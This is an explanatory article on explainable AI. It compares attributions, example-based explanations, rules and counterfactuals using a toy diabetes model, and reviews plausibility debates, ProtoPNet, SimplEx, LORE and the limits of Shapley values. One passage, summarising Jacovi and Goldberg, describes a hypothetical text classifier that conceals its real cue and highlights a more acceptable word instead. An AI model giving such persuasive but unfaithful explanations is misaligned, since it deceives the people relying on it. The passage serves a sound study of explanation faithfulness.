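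The May 2025 version of *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* replaces the tumour example with one about a model that tells bees from flies in photographs. People can't follow a heatmap that highlights an area with no recognisable feature, but they can follow one that highlights much the same parts of the picture as a person would. A third explanation adds text describing the highlighted features, which are flowers. The text lets anyone understand what the model did, even though flowers are a bad reason to call an insect a bee.

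This version also names the two missing steps. The minor premise is about the case ("this scan shows enhancement"), and the major premise is a general statement ("enhancement indicates a high grade").

### The chains for one patient

Jin and colleagues write out chains only for heatmaps, but the same analysis works for all eight forms. The patient from the toy model has high blood sugar, is overweight and exercises. Her score is 80, and 70 or more counts as high risk.

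*Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reviews philosophy and psychology to identify the kinds of reasoning an explanation should support. Deduction goes from premises to a conclusion, and induction from observed cases to a generalisation. Abduction goes from an observation to its most likely explanation, as when a doctor sees a rash and concludes that the patient has measles. Analogy goes from one case to another, and Wang and colleagues consider it a weak kind of induction because it relies on a single case.

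Feature attribution has been linked to causal attribution, which means listing the factors that may have influenced an outcome. This falls short of a causal explanation, which would pick out the key causes.

> High blood sugar +27.5, overweight +12.5, not inactive −5 → [together these lift her from the average of 45 to 80, which is above 70] → [high blood sugar and excess weight are signs of diabetes] → high risk

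The patient can compare the numbers but can't tell from them why a feature matters. Excess weight may contribute to diabetes, or doctors may test overweight people more often and so find more of their diabetes. The model could learn the same formula in both cases, and the attribution would be identical.

A list of separate numbers can also mislead readers about how features work together. Wang and colleagues built a diagnostic tool for intensive care and tried it with 14 clinicians. One thought it contradictory that systolic and diastolic blood pressure pushed a heart attack prediction in opposite directions. The clinicians wanted to see related features together.

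The other two feature-based forms leave different gaps:

> Average risk is 20 with normal blood sugar and 70 with high blood sugar → [what holds on average holds for her] → [high blood sugar is a sign of diabetes] → high risk

> Being overweight adds 10 points at normal blood sugar and 30 at high blood sugar → [she has both, so she gets the larger increase] → [excess weight is more dangerous when blood sugar is high] → high risk

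The step from the average to the individual is only roughly right, since high blood sugar raises the score by 50 points on average but raises this patient's by 60. The last step in the interaction chain requires knowing that weight and blood sugar affect each other. A patient who doesn't know this is in the same position as the neurosurgeon looking at an unfamiliar region.

Examples call for analogy and, when there are several, for induction.

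> An inactive patient with the same blood sugar and weight scores 90 → [the two are alike in what matters, and the difference in exercise doesn't matter] → high risk

With example-based explanations, the reader has to decide which similarities matter. Another of the patient's nearest neighbours differs from her only in weight and scores 50, so applying the same reasoning to that neighbour would lead to the wrong prediction. The clinicians in Wang and colleagues' study didn't trust an overall similarity score because they didn't know what it was based on, and preferred to compare the patients' vital signs themselves. Some wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms even if the diagnoses had been different.

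> The typical high-risk patient has high blood sugar, is overweight and is inactive → [this patient shares two of the three features] → [those two are enough] → high risk

Those two features are enough in this case, but the example doesn't show that. Someone who is overweight and inactive with normal blood sugar also shares two of the three features, and scores 30. Psychologists use the term representativeness bias for the tendency to judge a case by its resemblance to a category. Wang and colleagues suggest countering it by showing typical patients for several diagnoses and how each differs from the current patient.

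> The same patient without the excess weight would score 50 → [only her weight differs, so her weight made the difference] → [excess weight raises the risk of diabetes] → high risk

A counterfactual example comes closest to a causal explanation, because changing a cause should change its effect. If a patient learns that the model would not have predicted disease had she weighed less, she can infer that her weight affected the prediction. But the example can't show whether losing weight would prevent the disease. She may also conclude that her weight is the only reason for the prediction, although normal blood sugar would have changed it too.

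With all three kinds of example, the reader has to work out the model's reasoning for herself, as some of the laypeople in Jin and colleagues' user study remarked. Rules and trees leave much less to do:

> IF high blood sugar AND overweight THEN high risk → [she has high blood sugar and is overweight] → high risk

> Is blood sugar high? If so, is the patient overweight? If so, high risk → [the answer to both questions is yes] → high risk

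Applying a rule is deduction. The rule provides the general statement that the heatmap lacked, so the reader only has to check that the patient meets the conditions. If the rule is right 95% of the time, the conclusion becomes "probably high risk". The rule doesn't explain why the combination is dangerous, but the reader may not notice because she can reach the conclusion without knowing why. Some of the clinicians found the long rules in Wang and colleagues' tool tedious. One skimmed them, looking mainly for rules she didn't expect, which are presumably the ones a doctor can't explain from her own knowledge.

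All eight forms leave abduction, the choice of the best explanation, to the reader. Even a doctor who follows the whole chain must decide whether the best explanation for a high score is diabetes, a faulty blood test or a mistake by the model. Wang and colleagues describe a standard way to do this, which medical schools also teach. The doctor forms a hypothesis, works out what else would be true if it were correct, and looks for findings that would refute it. Most of the clinicians worked roughly like this, using the explanations as hints and then going back to the patient's data to check.

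### Reasons that readers add

The steps in square brackets come from the reader's knowledge of medicine, so they may not match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that people attribute intentions to AI systems much as they do to other people. In a 1944 psychology experiment, participants even attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes.

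Jacovi and Goldberg study systems that classify a text in two stages. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually call such a highlight faithful because the predictor had no other input. A reader will tend to see the highlight either as a summary, chosen before there was an answer, or as evidence, chosen to support an answer, but the two-stage design doesn't guarantee that it is either one.

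In one invented example, a reviewer enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" often appears in negative reviews. It has also learned to imitate human highlights, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. So it highlights "disappointed" instead, and the predictor classifies the review as negative. A reader will think the system made an innocent mistake about one word, but the system would have classified the review as positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

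They also tested whether highlights could carry hidden information by training another model to guess a system's prediction from only the positions of the highlighted words. For news articles with four possible topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 25% for random guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the design prevented them from doing so.

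Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order so that the model classifies the full text before the selector picks some words. A final check then confirms that the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. A reader can then correctly treat the highlighted words as evidence, though not as all the evidence.

The diabetes chains carry the same risk. A patient who reads "blood sugar +27.5" will probably assume that the model treats blood sugar as a sign of disease, because a doctor would. The attribution is evidence only that the score depends on blood sugar.

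### Is a fuller chain better?

Jin and colleagues argue that an explanation should include more of the chain of reasoning and leave less to the reader. They expect this to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A doctor who suspects a high-grade tumour may see enhancement in any highlighted patch. If the explanation includes the words "enhancement here", she can check the scan and may find none. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it in an experiment.

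*Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) describes the work that charts and heatmaps leave to users as an "interpretability gap". It proposes that the AI generate and evaluate the hypotheses itself, then present them in the conventions of the user's field.

Most of the clinicians in Wang and colleagues' study avoided the AI's prediction at first because they wanted to form their own opinion. Only one began with the prediction. He did so on his second patient, after the system had been right about his first, and got the diagnosis wrong. A single case proves little, but it fits research on medical reasoning which finds that starting from a diagnosis and looking for matching findings tends to cause errors. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend showing the patient's data and the attributions before the prediction, and helping doctors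 to test their own hypotheses.

A fuller chain of reasoning can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. Suppose the patient's blood sugar was high only because she had just eaten. The explanation might be that her blood sugar is high, that high blood sugar is a sign of diabetes, and that she is therefore at high risk. Every step sounds right, but a doctor who had to supply the middle step herself might have asked when the patient last ate.

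There is some evidence that convincing explanations lead people to trust an AI or agree with it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites an experiment in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions. It also reanalyses a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours on 25 scans each, with help from an AI and its heatmaps. They rated from 0 to 10 how well each heatmap matched their own judgement. The average was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the AI's and 3.82 when it didn't. The difference remained after adjustment for how easy each scan was. But the doctors had made an initial judgement before they saw the AI's, so some may have rated a heatmap highly because they already agreed with the prediction.

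Neither study compared fuller chains with shorter ones, so the risk that completeness itself persuades people is an inference. A fuller chain seems most useful when the reader can check each added step, such as a description of a visible region. The added steps also have to reflect how the model actually reached its decision. Otherwise they only replace the reader's guesses with machine-generated ones, a problem that also affects the step-by-step reasoning written by language models.

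### The dispute over plausibility

Plausibility seems a natural way to judge explanations if readers can only follow those that fit what they know. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility necessary for every purpose of explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful, and plausible to be intelligible. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, keeps plausibility among its criteria because explanations that match human expectations are easier to interpret and accept. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that users may benefit less from exhaustive detail about the algorithm than from an explanation that fits their situation, but concedes that such an explanation can be unfaithful or false.

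The flower explanation is a counterexample to the claim that plausibility is necessary, at least if researchers compute plausibility in the usual way, as overlap with the features that people consider important. But if "plausible" means that an explanation makes sense to the reader, supporters of the claim could reply that the text made the flower explanation plausible. Jin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their objection applies mainly to computed plausibility, so the dispute is partly about what the word means.

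There are strong objections to computed measures that compare explanations with human knowledge. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that this knowledge is independent of the model, so the comparison reveals little about how the model works. Jin and colleagues compare an explanation algorithm to a microscope, and nobody should choose a microscope because its images match their expectations.

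Plausibility can still be informative about the model. If researchers keep the explanation algorithm the same and train the model to produce more plausible explanations, the model may learn to use features closer to those people use. But if they keep the model the same and make only the explanations more plausible, the explanations for its wrong predictions also become more plausible.

To test this, Jin and colleagues compared 16 algorithms that explained the same tumour-grading models. They called an explanation misleading if it was highly plausible even though the model gave the correct answer a low probability. Algorithms with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. Some correlation was almost inevitable because the definition of misleading includes high plausibility, which is also the point they were making.

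They also prove that plausible explanations can't make a person and an AI more accurate together than the better of the two alone, if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right. In their simplified setting, a doctor either accepts the AI's answer, with a probability that depends on how plausible the explanation is, or relies on her own judgement. If she accepts a share p of the answers, whether they are right or wrong, then:

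Team accuracy = p × AI accuracy + (1 − p) × doctor's accuracy

This is a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and the doctor's, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. For example, if the AI is right 85% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time and she accepts 90% of its answers, the team is right 84.5% of the time. If wrong answers come with odd explanations, so that she accepts 90% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones, the team's accuracy rises to 90.5%. The proof assumes she has no other way of knowing when to rely on the AI. A doctor who knows which kinds of scan she finds difficult could do better than the formula gives.

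Jacovi and Goldberg object on ethical grounds to explanations designed to persuade. The person giving an explanation may want to persuade someone that a decision is correct, but the person receiving it wants to understand how the model made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg compare a wrong prediction with an honest explanation to an innocent mistake, and a wrong prediction with an explanation designed to persuade to a lie.

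Jin and colleagues' own proposal, that plausibility should reflect the quality of the prediction, leads to a measure they call verifiability:

V = ρ(p, q)

Here p is the plausibility of each explanation, q is the quality of each prediction, and ρ is the correlation between them across many cases. When V is high, a doctor can use the plausibility of an explanation to judge whether to accept the prediction. Jin and colleagues calculated V for the 16 algorithms on the tumour task, measuring plausibility as the share of the highlighted area inside the tumour. The best two, which hide parts of the scan and measure how the prediction changes, scored 0.52. Kernel SHAP scored 0.30 and LIME 0.28. Even with the best algorithms, a sensible-looking heatmap was only a moderate sign that the model had graded the tumour correctly.

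## How can two forms be joined in one explanation?

A designer can join two forms on the screen or in the algorithm. To join them on the screen, she runs two separate methods and shows their outputs side by side, or lets the reader open one from the other, for instance by tapping a feature in a list to see a comparable patient. To join them in the algorithm, she produces both with a single computation. Joining on the screen is easier and works with almost any pair of methods, but the reader may get answers to slightly different questions.

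### A similar case with the difference marked

Suppose the clinic shows the diabetes patient, whose score is 80, a similar patient whose score is 50. Both have high blood sugar and exercise, but the second patient isn't overweight. The display marks weight as the only difference and shows the attribution for weight beside it. That attribution could be either of two numbers.

| | The patient | Similar patient | Attribution against the clinic's average | Attribution against the similar patient |
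|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood sugar | Yes | Yes | +27.5 | 0 |
| **Overweight (differs)** | **Yes** | **No** | **+12.5** | **+30** |
| Inactive | No | No | −5 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 50 | 45 + 35 = 80 | 50 + 30 = 80 |

If the designer reuses the Shapley values from earlier, the patient reads that she and the man on the screen differ only in weight, that their scores are 30 points apart, and that weight contributes 12.5 points. Both explanations are correct, but the 12.5 points are relative to the clinic's average patient, not to the man.

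Using the similar patient as the baseline solves this. The attribution then explains the gap between the two scores, and all 30 points go to weight. The forms are now joined in the algorithm, because the choice of case determines the numbers. The reader has less to add:

> A patient who differs only in weight scores 50 → excess weight adds 30 points for someone with her blood sugar and exercise habits → [excess weight is a sign of diabetes] → high risk

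The two cases differed in only one feature, so she could have subtracted 50 from 80 herself. The attribution helps more when several features differ. In a comparison with someone who has none of the risk factors, for example, it divides the 70-point gap into 50 for blood sugar and 20 for weight, which she couldn't have worked out from the two cases. As before, the numbers don't show that the two features reinforce each other.

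The zero for blood sugar means only that both patients have high blood sugar. A label such as "same in both" would keep her from thinking that blood sugar had no influence. The explanation also depends on which case the system picks. If it had picked the inactive neighbour who scores 90, the display would mark exercise with −10, and the explanation would no longer include weight.

### Features with examples

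Marking a difference is harder in a photograph, which doesn't come with a list of features. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), a neural network that classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs.

The first layers divide the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describe each patch with a few hundred numbers. The network also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. Each prototype is the description of one patch from a training photograph, such as the head of a particular woodpecker. For every prototype p, the network finds the patch z in the new photograph with the closest description and turns the distance into a similarity score:

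similarity = max over z of log [ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ]

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high for a near-perfect match and approaches zero as the distance grows. The model predicts the species with the highest weighted sum of these scores. In one example, a red-bellied woodpecker gets 6.499 for its head and 4.392 for its wing. The reader sees a box around the head, the training photograph it resembles, and the similarity score.

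This combines a typical example with a feature attribution, and the attribution is exact because the network really does add up these numbers. The example also supplies a step that heatmaps leave out, namely what the highlighted region is supposed to show:

> Highlighted patch → resembles the head of this red-bellied woodpecker → [the resemblance is in something that matters] → red-bellied woodpecker

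To get usable prototypes, Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages. They first train it so that each photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own species, and its patches stay far from the prototypes of other species. They then replace each prototype with the nearest real patch from the same species, so that it can be shown as part of a photograph. Finally, they readjust the weights, pushing those that link a prototype to other species towards zero. Otherwise the network might classify a bird as one species mainly because it doesn't look like another.

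The main drawback of ProtoPNet is that it can't explain an existing model. Someone has to train a new one, which may be less accurate. Across six underlying networks, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below that of the ordinary version to 2.9 points above it. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the full explanation then includes thirty prototypes per species.

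As evidence that the prototypes make sense, Chen and colleagues show the image patches closest to some of them. One prototype matches the heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another matches the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Prototypes that match patches from a mixture of species usually show background, and the software can remove them automatically. The researchers inspected the matches themselves, so this evidence doesn't establish whether birdwatchers would find them convincing.

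Patches with similar descriptions inside the model may not look alike to a person. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, notes that noise and JPEG compression can corrupt the similarity scores, even when a person may not notice the change. The box around a patch is also only approximate, because pixels outside it can influence the patch's description.

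One reply is to explain the prototypes as well, which *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) does in a separate step after training. For a red wing patch, a useful explanation would show whether the colour or the shape made it match. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) instead aims to let people correct such networks in real time when the prototypes make no sense to them. This depends on somebody noticing a strange match. Explaining the prototypes helps a reader do that, but it leaves the match in place.

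A hospital that already has a model may prefer SimplEx, which Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) describe in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*. SimplEx expresses a new case as a mixture of known cases. The user chooses the known cases, called the corpus, which could be patients a doctor has treated. SimplEx takes the network's internal description h of the new patient and looks for the weights that best reproduce it from the descriptions of the corpus patients:

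h ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … , where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1

In one example, a model predicts that a patient, Joe, will die of prostate cancer. SimplEx represents him as a mix of 66% Bill, who died of it, and 34% Max, who survived. The method requires the network's last layer to be linear so that the same weights also combine the model's outputs. If the raw output, before the model converts it into a probability, were 3 for Bill and −1 for Max, Joe's would be about 0.66 × 3 − 0.34 × 1 = 1.64.

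SimplEx then works out which features are responsible. It starts from a baseline patient, gradually changes his features into Bill's, and measures how far each feature moves the internal description in Joe's direction. These numbers show which similarities matter, which a reader given only a similar example would normally have to decide. But they depend on the baseline, so a feature that has the same value in Bill and the baseline patient gets zero, even if Joe has that value too and the model relies on it.

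Crabbé and colleagues tested both parts. For a model trained on American prostate cancer patients, a mixture of about five patients from a corpus of 100 was enough to reproduce a new patient's description almost perfectly. To test the feature contributions, they blacked out the pixels their method ranked most important in a corpus of handwritten digit images. This damaged the mixture more than blacking out the pixels chosen by a standard attribution method, but the advantage disappeared when they removed many pixels.

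When no mixture fits well, the remaining error can serve as a warning. British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease, tended to have larger errors with an American corpus. The choice of corpus can also change the explanation completely. For one British patient whom the model misclassified, the mixture from the American corpus looked reassuring because all the patients in it were similar to him and correctly classified. In the British corpus, the most relevant patient was one the model had also misclassified.

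Ten clinicians looked at the explanation for Joe. Nine agreed that it was important to know which features make two patients more or less alike, and six thought the weights were important. Four thought clinicians should be able to choose the corpus, and five disagreed. They rated statements about a single example, so their answers show interest in the combination but not that it improves judgement. SimplEx also needs access to the inside of the network. Sometimes several sets of weights fit equally well, so another mixture would be just as valid an explanation.

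### Rules with counterfactuals

A decision tree contains both rules and counterfactuals, since some branches lead to the patient's prediction and others to a different one. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) use this property in LORE, a four-step method introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*.

1. Generate neighbours of the case. LORE starts with many copies of it, then repeatedly swaps feature values between copies, changes some at random and keeps the best results.
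2. Run the model on the neighbours and fit a small decision tree to its predictions.
3. Follow the case down the tree. The conditions along its path form the rule.
4. Find the paths that end in a different prediction and keep those with the fewest conditions that the case fails to meet. These are the counterfactual rules.

In the first step, LORE scores each candidate neighbour z of the case x with a fitness function:

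fitness(z) = [1 if z has the wanted prediction] + [1 − d(x, z)] − [1 if z is identical to x]

The distance d runs from 0 to 1. LORE generates neighbours with the same prediction as x in one run and neighbours with a different prediction in another, so the tree is trained on plenty of cases on both sides of the decision boundary.

In Guidotti and colleagues' example, a bank's model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule is "IF 25 or younger AND clerk AND income at most 900 THEN refuse". Four other paths end in approval. Two of them require only one change, either an income above 900 or a different job. LORE discards the other two because they require her to be over 25 and to change something else.

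For the diabetes patient, the tree from earlier asks about blood sugar first and then about weight. LORE would read off these rules from it:

- IF high blood sugar AND overweight THEN high risk
- IF normal blood sugar THEN not high risk
- IF high blood sugar AND not overweight THEN not high risk

The counterfactuals show what happens to people outside the first rule, which the rule alone does not. The rule includes her blood sugar as well as her weight, so she is less likely to think her weight is the only reason.

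Counting conditions is a crude measure of how hard a change is, because finding a new job counts the same as earning a little more. Some changes are impossible, as in an example Guidotti and colleagues give from data on criminal defendants, where the rule for high risk includes being African-American and one counterfactual is being Native American. The defendant cannot act on this, but it may be the most important part of the explanation for someone checking the model for discrimination.

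The tests of LORE used three types of model and three datasets about income, reoffending and credit. The tree gave the same prediction as the model for 96% of the cases it was meant to explain, but for only 59% of the counterfactual cases. Other ways of generating neighbours did worse on these cases, at 35% to 50%. With LORE, then, a person who made the suggested change would have received the same prediction as before about four times in ten.

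Joining the forms in the algorithm can hide this problem. The rule and the counterfactuals come from the same tree, so they never contradict each other, and the reader cannot tell that one is much less reliable than the other. A designer could run the original model on each counterfactual case before showing it, which takes one extra prediction per case. *ReasonX* (2026), a more recent method that also extracts contrasting rules from trees, does use the original model to calculate how faithful those rules are.

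*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024), which compared LORE with other methods, reports that in rare cases LORE returned no rule. LORE's handling of categories could also produce impossible people, such as someone both single and married. Because the neighbours are partly random, a second run can give a different rule. A later version of LORE addresses this by generating several sets of neighbours and merging the resulting trees into one. Guidotti and colleagues left it to future experiments to test whether people understand the explanations.

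### Rules with attributions

Rules contain thresholds, which attributions lack, but don't show how much each condition matters, as attributions do. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) combines the two on screen to explain a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

XALIGN collects the rules from every tree in the forest and separately calculates attributions for a set of test cases with TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME. It shows one grid for each attribution method, with a row for each feature and a column for each range of values. Each cell's colour shows the average attribution for cases in that range, red if it pushes towards the selected class and blue if it pushes away. A square drawn over the colour shows how many rules for that class involve the range.

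In a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, savings of less than 100 Deutschmarks get a red cell from all three methods and a large square. A reader can be fairly confident that this pattern isn't an artefact of one method, though it could still be a bad reason to refuse a loan.

However, XALIGN counts rules instead of showing them. In the diabetes model, the rule "IF high blood sugar AND overweight" would add one to the square for blood sugar and one to the square for weight, but the squares wouldn't show that the rule requires both conditions. This loss matters because an attribution can't show that either.

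A large square doesn't imply a large effect, because a condition deep inside a tree adds to the count even if hardly any cases reach it. For example, in a second dataset, about ice in clouds, the minimum height of a cloud event appears in many rules but has mostly pale cells.

Three experts tried the system, and all agreed that they could identify the features behind the predictions and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and all three found the reasons for a particular prediction hard to work out. The meteorological data specialist, who knew less about XAI than the other two, had trouble connecting the rules with the attributions. The evaluation didn't compare the joint view with a simpler display, so it can't show that the joint view is better than rules or attributions alone.

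Another way to join the two forms is to calculate one from the other. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that predicts the risk of arm lymphedema, a swelling that can follow radiotherapy for breast cancer. The model contains 301 rules, and several may apply to the same patient. The method groups related features into factors, such as smoking history, and scores each factor by how often it appears in the conditions of the rules that apply.

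The score adapts tf-idf, a measure that search engines use to find words that are frequent in one document but rare in others. Rules take the place of documents, and factors take the place of words. Umbrico and colleagues want the opposite of a search engine, since a factor that appears in most of the rules should count as important, so they invert the result:

relevance = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

where t is the factor's average tf-idf score. This formula has two problems. Because t is never negative, relevance can't exceed 0.5, although the method is meant to give values up to 1. The ranking can also go wrong. Suppose seven rules of equal length and coverage apply to a patient, and each mentions a factor at most once. Then t is proportional to s × log(7/s), where s is the number of rules that mention the factor. This comes to about 1.9 for a factor in one rule, 2.2 for a factor in four and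 0 for a factor in all seven. A lower t means higher relevance, so the factor in one rule ranks above the factor in four.

Even a corrected score would measure how often a factor appears, not how much it changes the risk or in which direction. Thirty people, some of them AI experts, nevertheless rated the factor scores as easier to interpret and more useful than the raw rules, whether they saw them as a chart or a list. But the scores replaced the rules on the screen, so a patient who reads that her body mass index has a weight of 85% no longer sees the threshold she is above. The study suggests that people prefer a summary to the model's raw output, but it does not show whether they would want both.

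The conversion also works in the other direction. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) turns attributions into rules for data such as heartbeat recordings. Each rule appears on the chart as a set of ranges that the curve has to pass through. A dotted curve from a case of the opposite class shows where that case leaves the ranges, so the reader gets a rule and a contrasting example in one picture. The dotted curve is a real recording and may differ from the patient's in many places, so it is a less precise guide to what would have to change than a minimal counterfactual.

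Some researchers want a single method to produce every form of explanation. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) argues that tree-based methods such as LORE tend to give overcomplicated rules that don't match the SHAP values for the same case, and proposes one mechanism for rules, counterfactuals and visual explanations. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) take a more modular approach in *Explanations Go Linear*. Their method learns to describe each case by weighted sums of its original features, with weights that vary from case to case. It then trains a simple model on these descriptions to imitate the original model. A linear model yields attributions, and a decision tree yields rules and counterfactual rules. A designer who wants both attributions and rules has to train both simple models, which can disagree about a patient even though they use the same description of her.

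## What if two forms disagree about the same prediction?

Two explanations of the same prediction can seem to contradict each other even when both are exact. In the diabetes patient's attribution, blood sugar matters more than twice as much as weight, and exercise matters a little. Her rule, "IF high blood sugar AND overweight THEN high risk", makes blood sugar and weight equally necessary and leaves out exercise.

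The attribution explains her score of 80, while the rule explains why that score puts her in the high-risk class. Blood sugar and weight affect the score by different amounts, but it reaches the cut-off of 70 only with both. Exercise affects her score but not her class.

The conflict disappears if the attribution also explains the class. If each high-risk profile counts as 1 and every other profile as 0, the average is 0.25, which leaves 0.75 to divide among the patient's features. Learning either that she has high blood sugar or that she is overweight raises the average by 0.25, to 0.5, and then learning the other fact adds 0.5. Each of these two features therefore gets the average of 0.25 and 0.5, which is 0.375, and exercise gets 0.

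| Feature | Attribution for the score | Attribution for the class | In the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood sugar | +27.5 | +0.375 | Yes |
| Overweight | +12.5 | +0.375 | Yes |
| Not inactive | −5 | 0 | No |

*GRANITE* (2026) presents a method for finding cases where attributions agree. It defines two attributions as disagreeing only if they describe the same behaviour of the model and the same type of influence. A local and a global explanation can therefore differ without disagreeing, because they describe different things.

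### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Rules and counterfactuals are easier to reconcile, because logic ties them together. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, start from two definitions. A set S of features is sufficient if the patient's values on S guarantee her prediction, whatever values the other features take:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that matches x on S

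A set C is contrastive if changing only features in C can alter the prediction:

f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ that matches x outside C

A set of either kind is minimal if it contains no smaller set of the same kind. A minimal sufficient set amounts to a rule with 100% precision and no unnecessary conditions. A minimal contrastive set lists the features that a counterfactual has to change. The diabetes patient has one minimal sufficient set, {G, W}, and two minimal contrastive sets, {G} and {W}.

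Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa, so each family determines the other. A hitting set shares at least one feature with every set in a family. In the patient's case, a set that hits both {G} and {W} must contain both features, so the only minimal hitting set is {G, W}. Either feature alone hits {G, W}, so its minimal hitting sets are {G} and {W}.

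The reverse can also happen. Suppose the clinic invites everyone with a score of 20 or more to a follow-up appointment. Either high blood sugar or being overweight alone guarantees an invitation, so {G} and {W} are now the sufficient sets. The patient would have to lose both risk factors to avoid the invitation, so the only minimal contrastive set is {G, W}.

A sufficient set must share at least one feature with every contrastive set. Otherwise, someone could change the prediction without changing any feature in the sufficient set, which is impossible by definition. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive set must be sufficient. If it weren't, changing features outside it could change the prediction, and those features would include a contrastive set that shares no feature with it.

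An exact rule and an exact counterfactual therefore can't contradict each other, but tools such as Anchors and LORE only approximate them. If a counterfactual still meets all of a rule's conditions, either the rule has exceptions or the counterfactual doesn't change the prediction. Running the model on the counterfactual will show which.

When there are more than two classes, the result covers "why high risk and not something else?" but not "why high risk and not low risk?" Suppose scores below 40 are low risk and scores from 40 to 69 are medium. Losing weight would bring the patient only to 50, so {G} is the only minimal set that can take her to low risk. The set that hits it is also {G}, but high blood sugar alone doesn't guarantee a high-risk prediction.

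Two correct rules can also differ. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal set for tree-based models trained on six datasets. In the German credit data, an applicant had on average 59 minimal sufficient sets and 67 minimal contrastive sets. A bank could therefore give two applicants with identical records different rules, both correct.

### Features that no rule contains

Some disagreements remain even when the attribution and the rule explain the same output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three yes/no features, the function (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃). This function could describe a diabetes model that goes by a fasting blood test if the patient has fasted and by a long-term blood test if she hasn't.

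The model predicts no diabetes for a patient who has fasted and has a negative fasting test but a positive long-term test. The only minimal sufficient set for this prediction is that she fasted and her fasting test was negative. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if no minimal sufficient set contains it, so the long-term test is irrelevant here. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that, by the hitting-set result, an irrelevant feature can't be in a minimal contrastive set either.

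The Shapley calculation still gives the long-term test a value. When all eight profiles are equally common, the average prediction is 0.5, so the Shapley values of the patient's features must add up to −0.5 to reach the patient's prediction of 0.

| Order of arrival | Has fasted | Negative fasting test | Positive long-term test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasted, fasting test, long-term test | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
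| Fasted, long-term test, fasting test | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Fasting test, fasted, long-term test | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Fasting test, long-term test, fasted | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Long-term test, fasted, fasting test | −0.25 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Long-term test, fasting test, fasted | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.25 | −0.375 | +0.125 |

The long-term test contributes in the three orders where we learn its result before we learn that she has fasted. In those orders, a positive result tells us something because we don't yet know which test the model will use.

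The opposite can happen too. If another patient has fasted and both of her tests are positive, the model predicts diabetes. The feature "fasted" then gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, although "fasted and positive fasting test" is one of her two minimal sufficient sets.

To see how common this is, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 possible functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value, ignoring the sign, than a relevant one in at least one case. Each function has 16 cases, and they counted 105,184 such problems among all 1,048,576 cases, so at most about one case in ten had one. For models trained on six small benchmark datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 59% of cases.

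These models are all small, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by the same two researchers, proves that functions with these problems exist for any number of features above two or three. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models that predict numbers, where a set of features counts as sufficient if it keeps the output similar.

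### What Shapley values are meant to measure

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they were never meant to identify minimal sufficient sets. Huang and Marques-Silva's notion of irrelevance concerns what the model does once it has every fact about a patient. A Shapley value averages over all the stages at which only some of the facts are known, and the long-term test matters at some of those stages. Similarly, when attribution methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which one is correct, because that amounts to asking which mathematical properties someone prefers.

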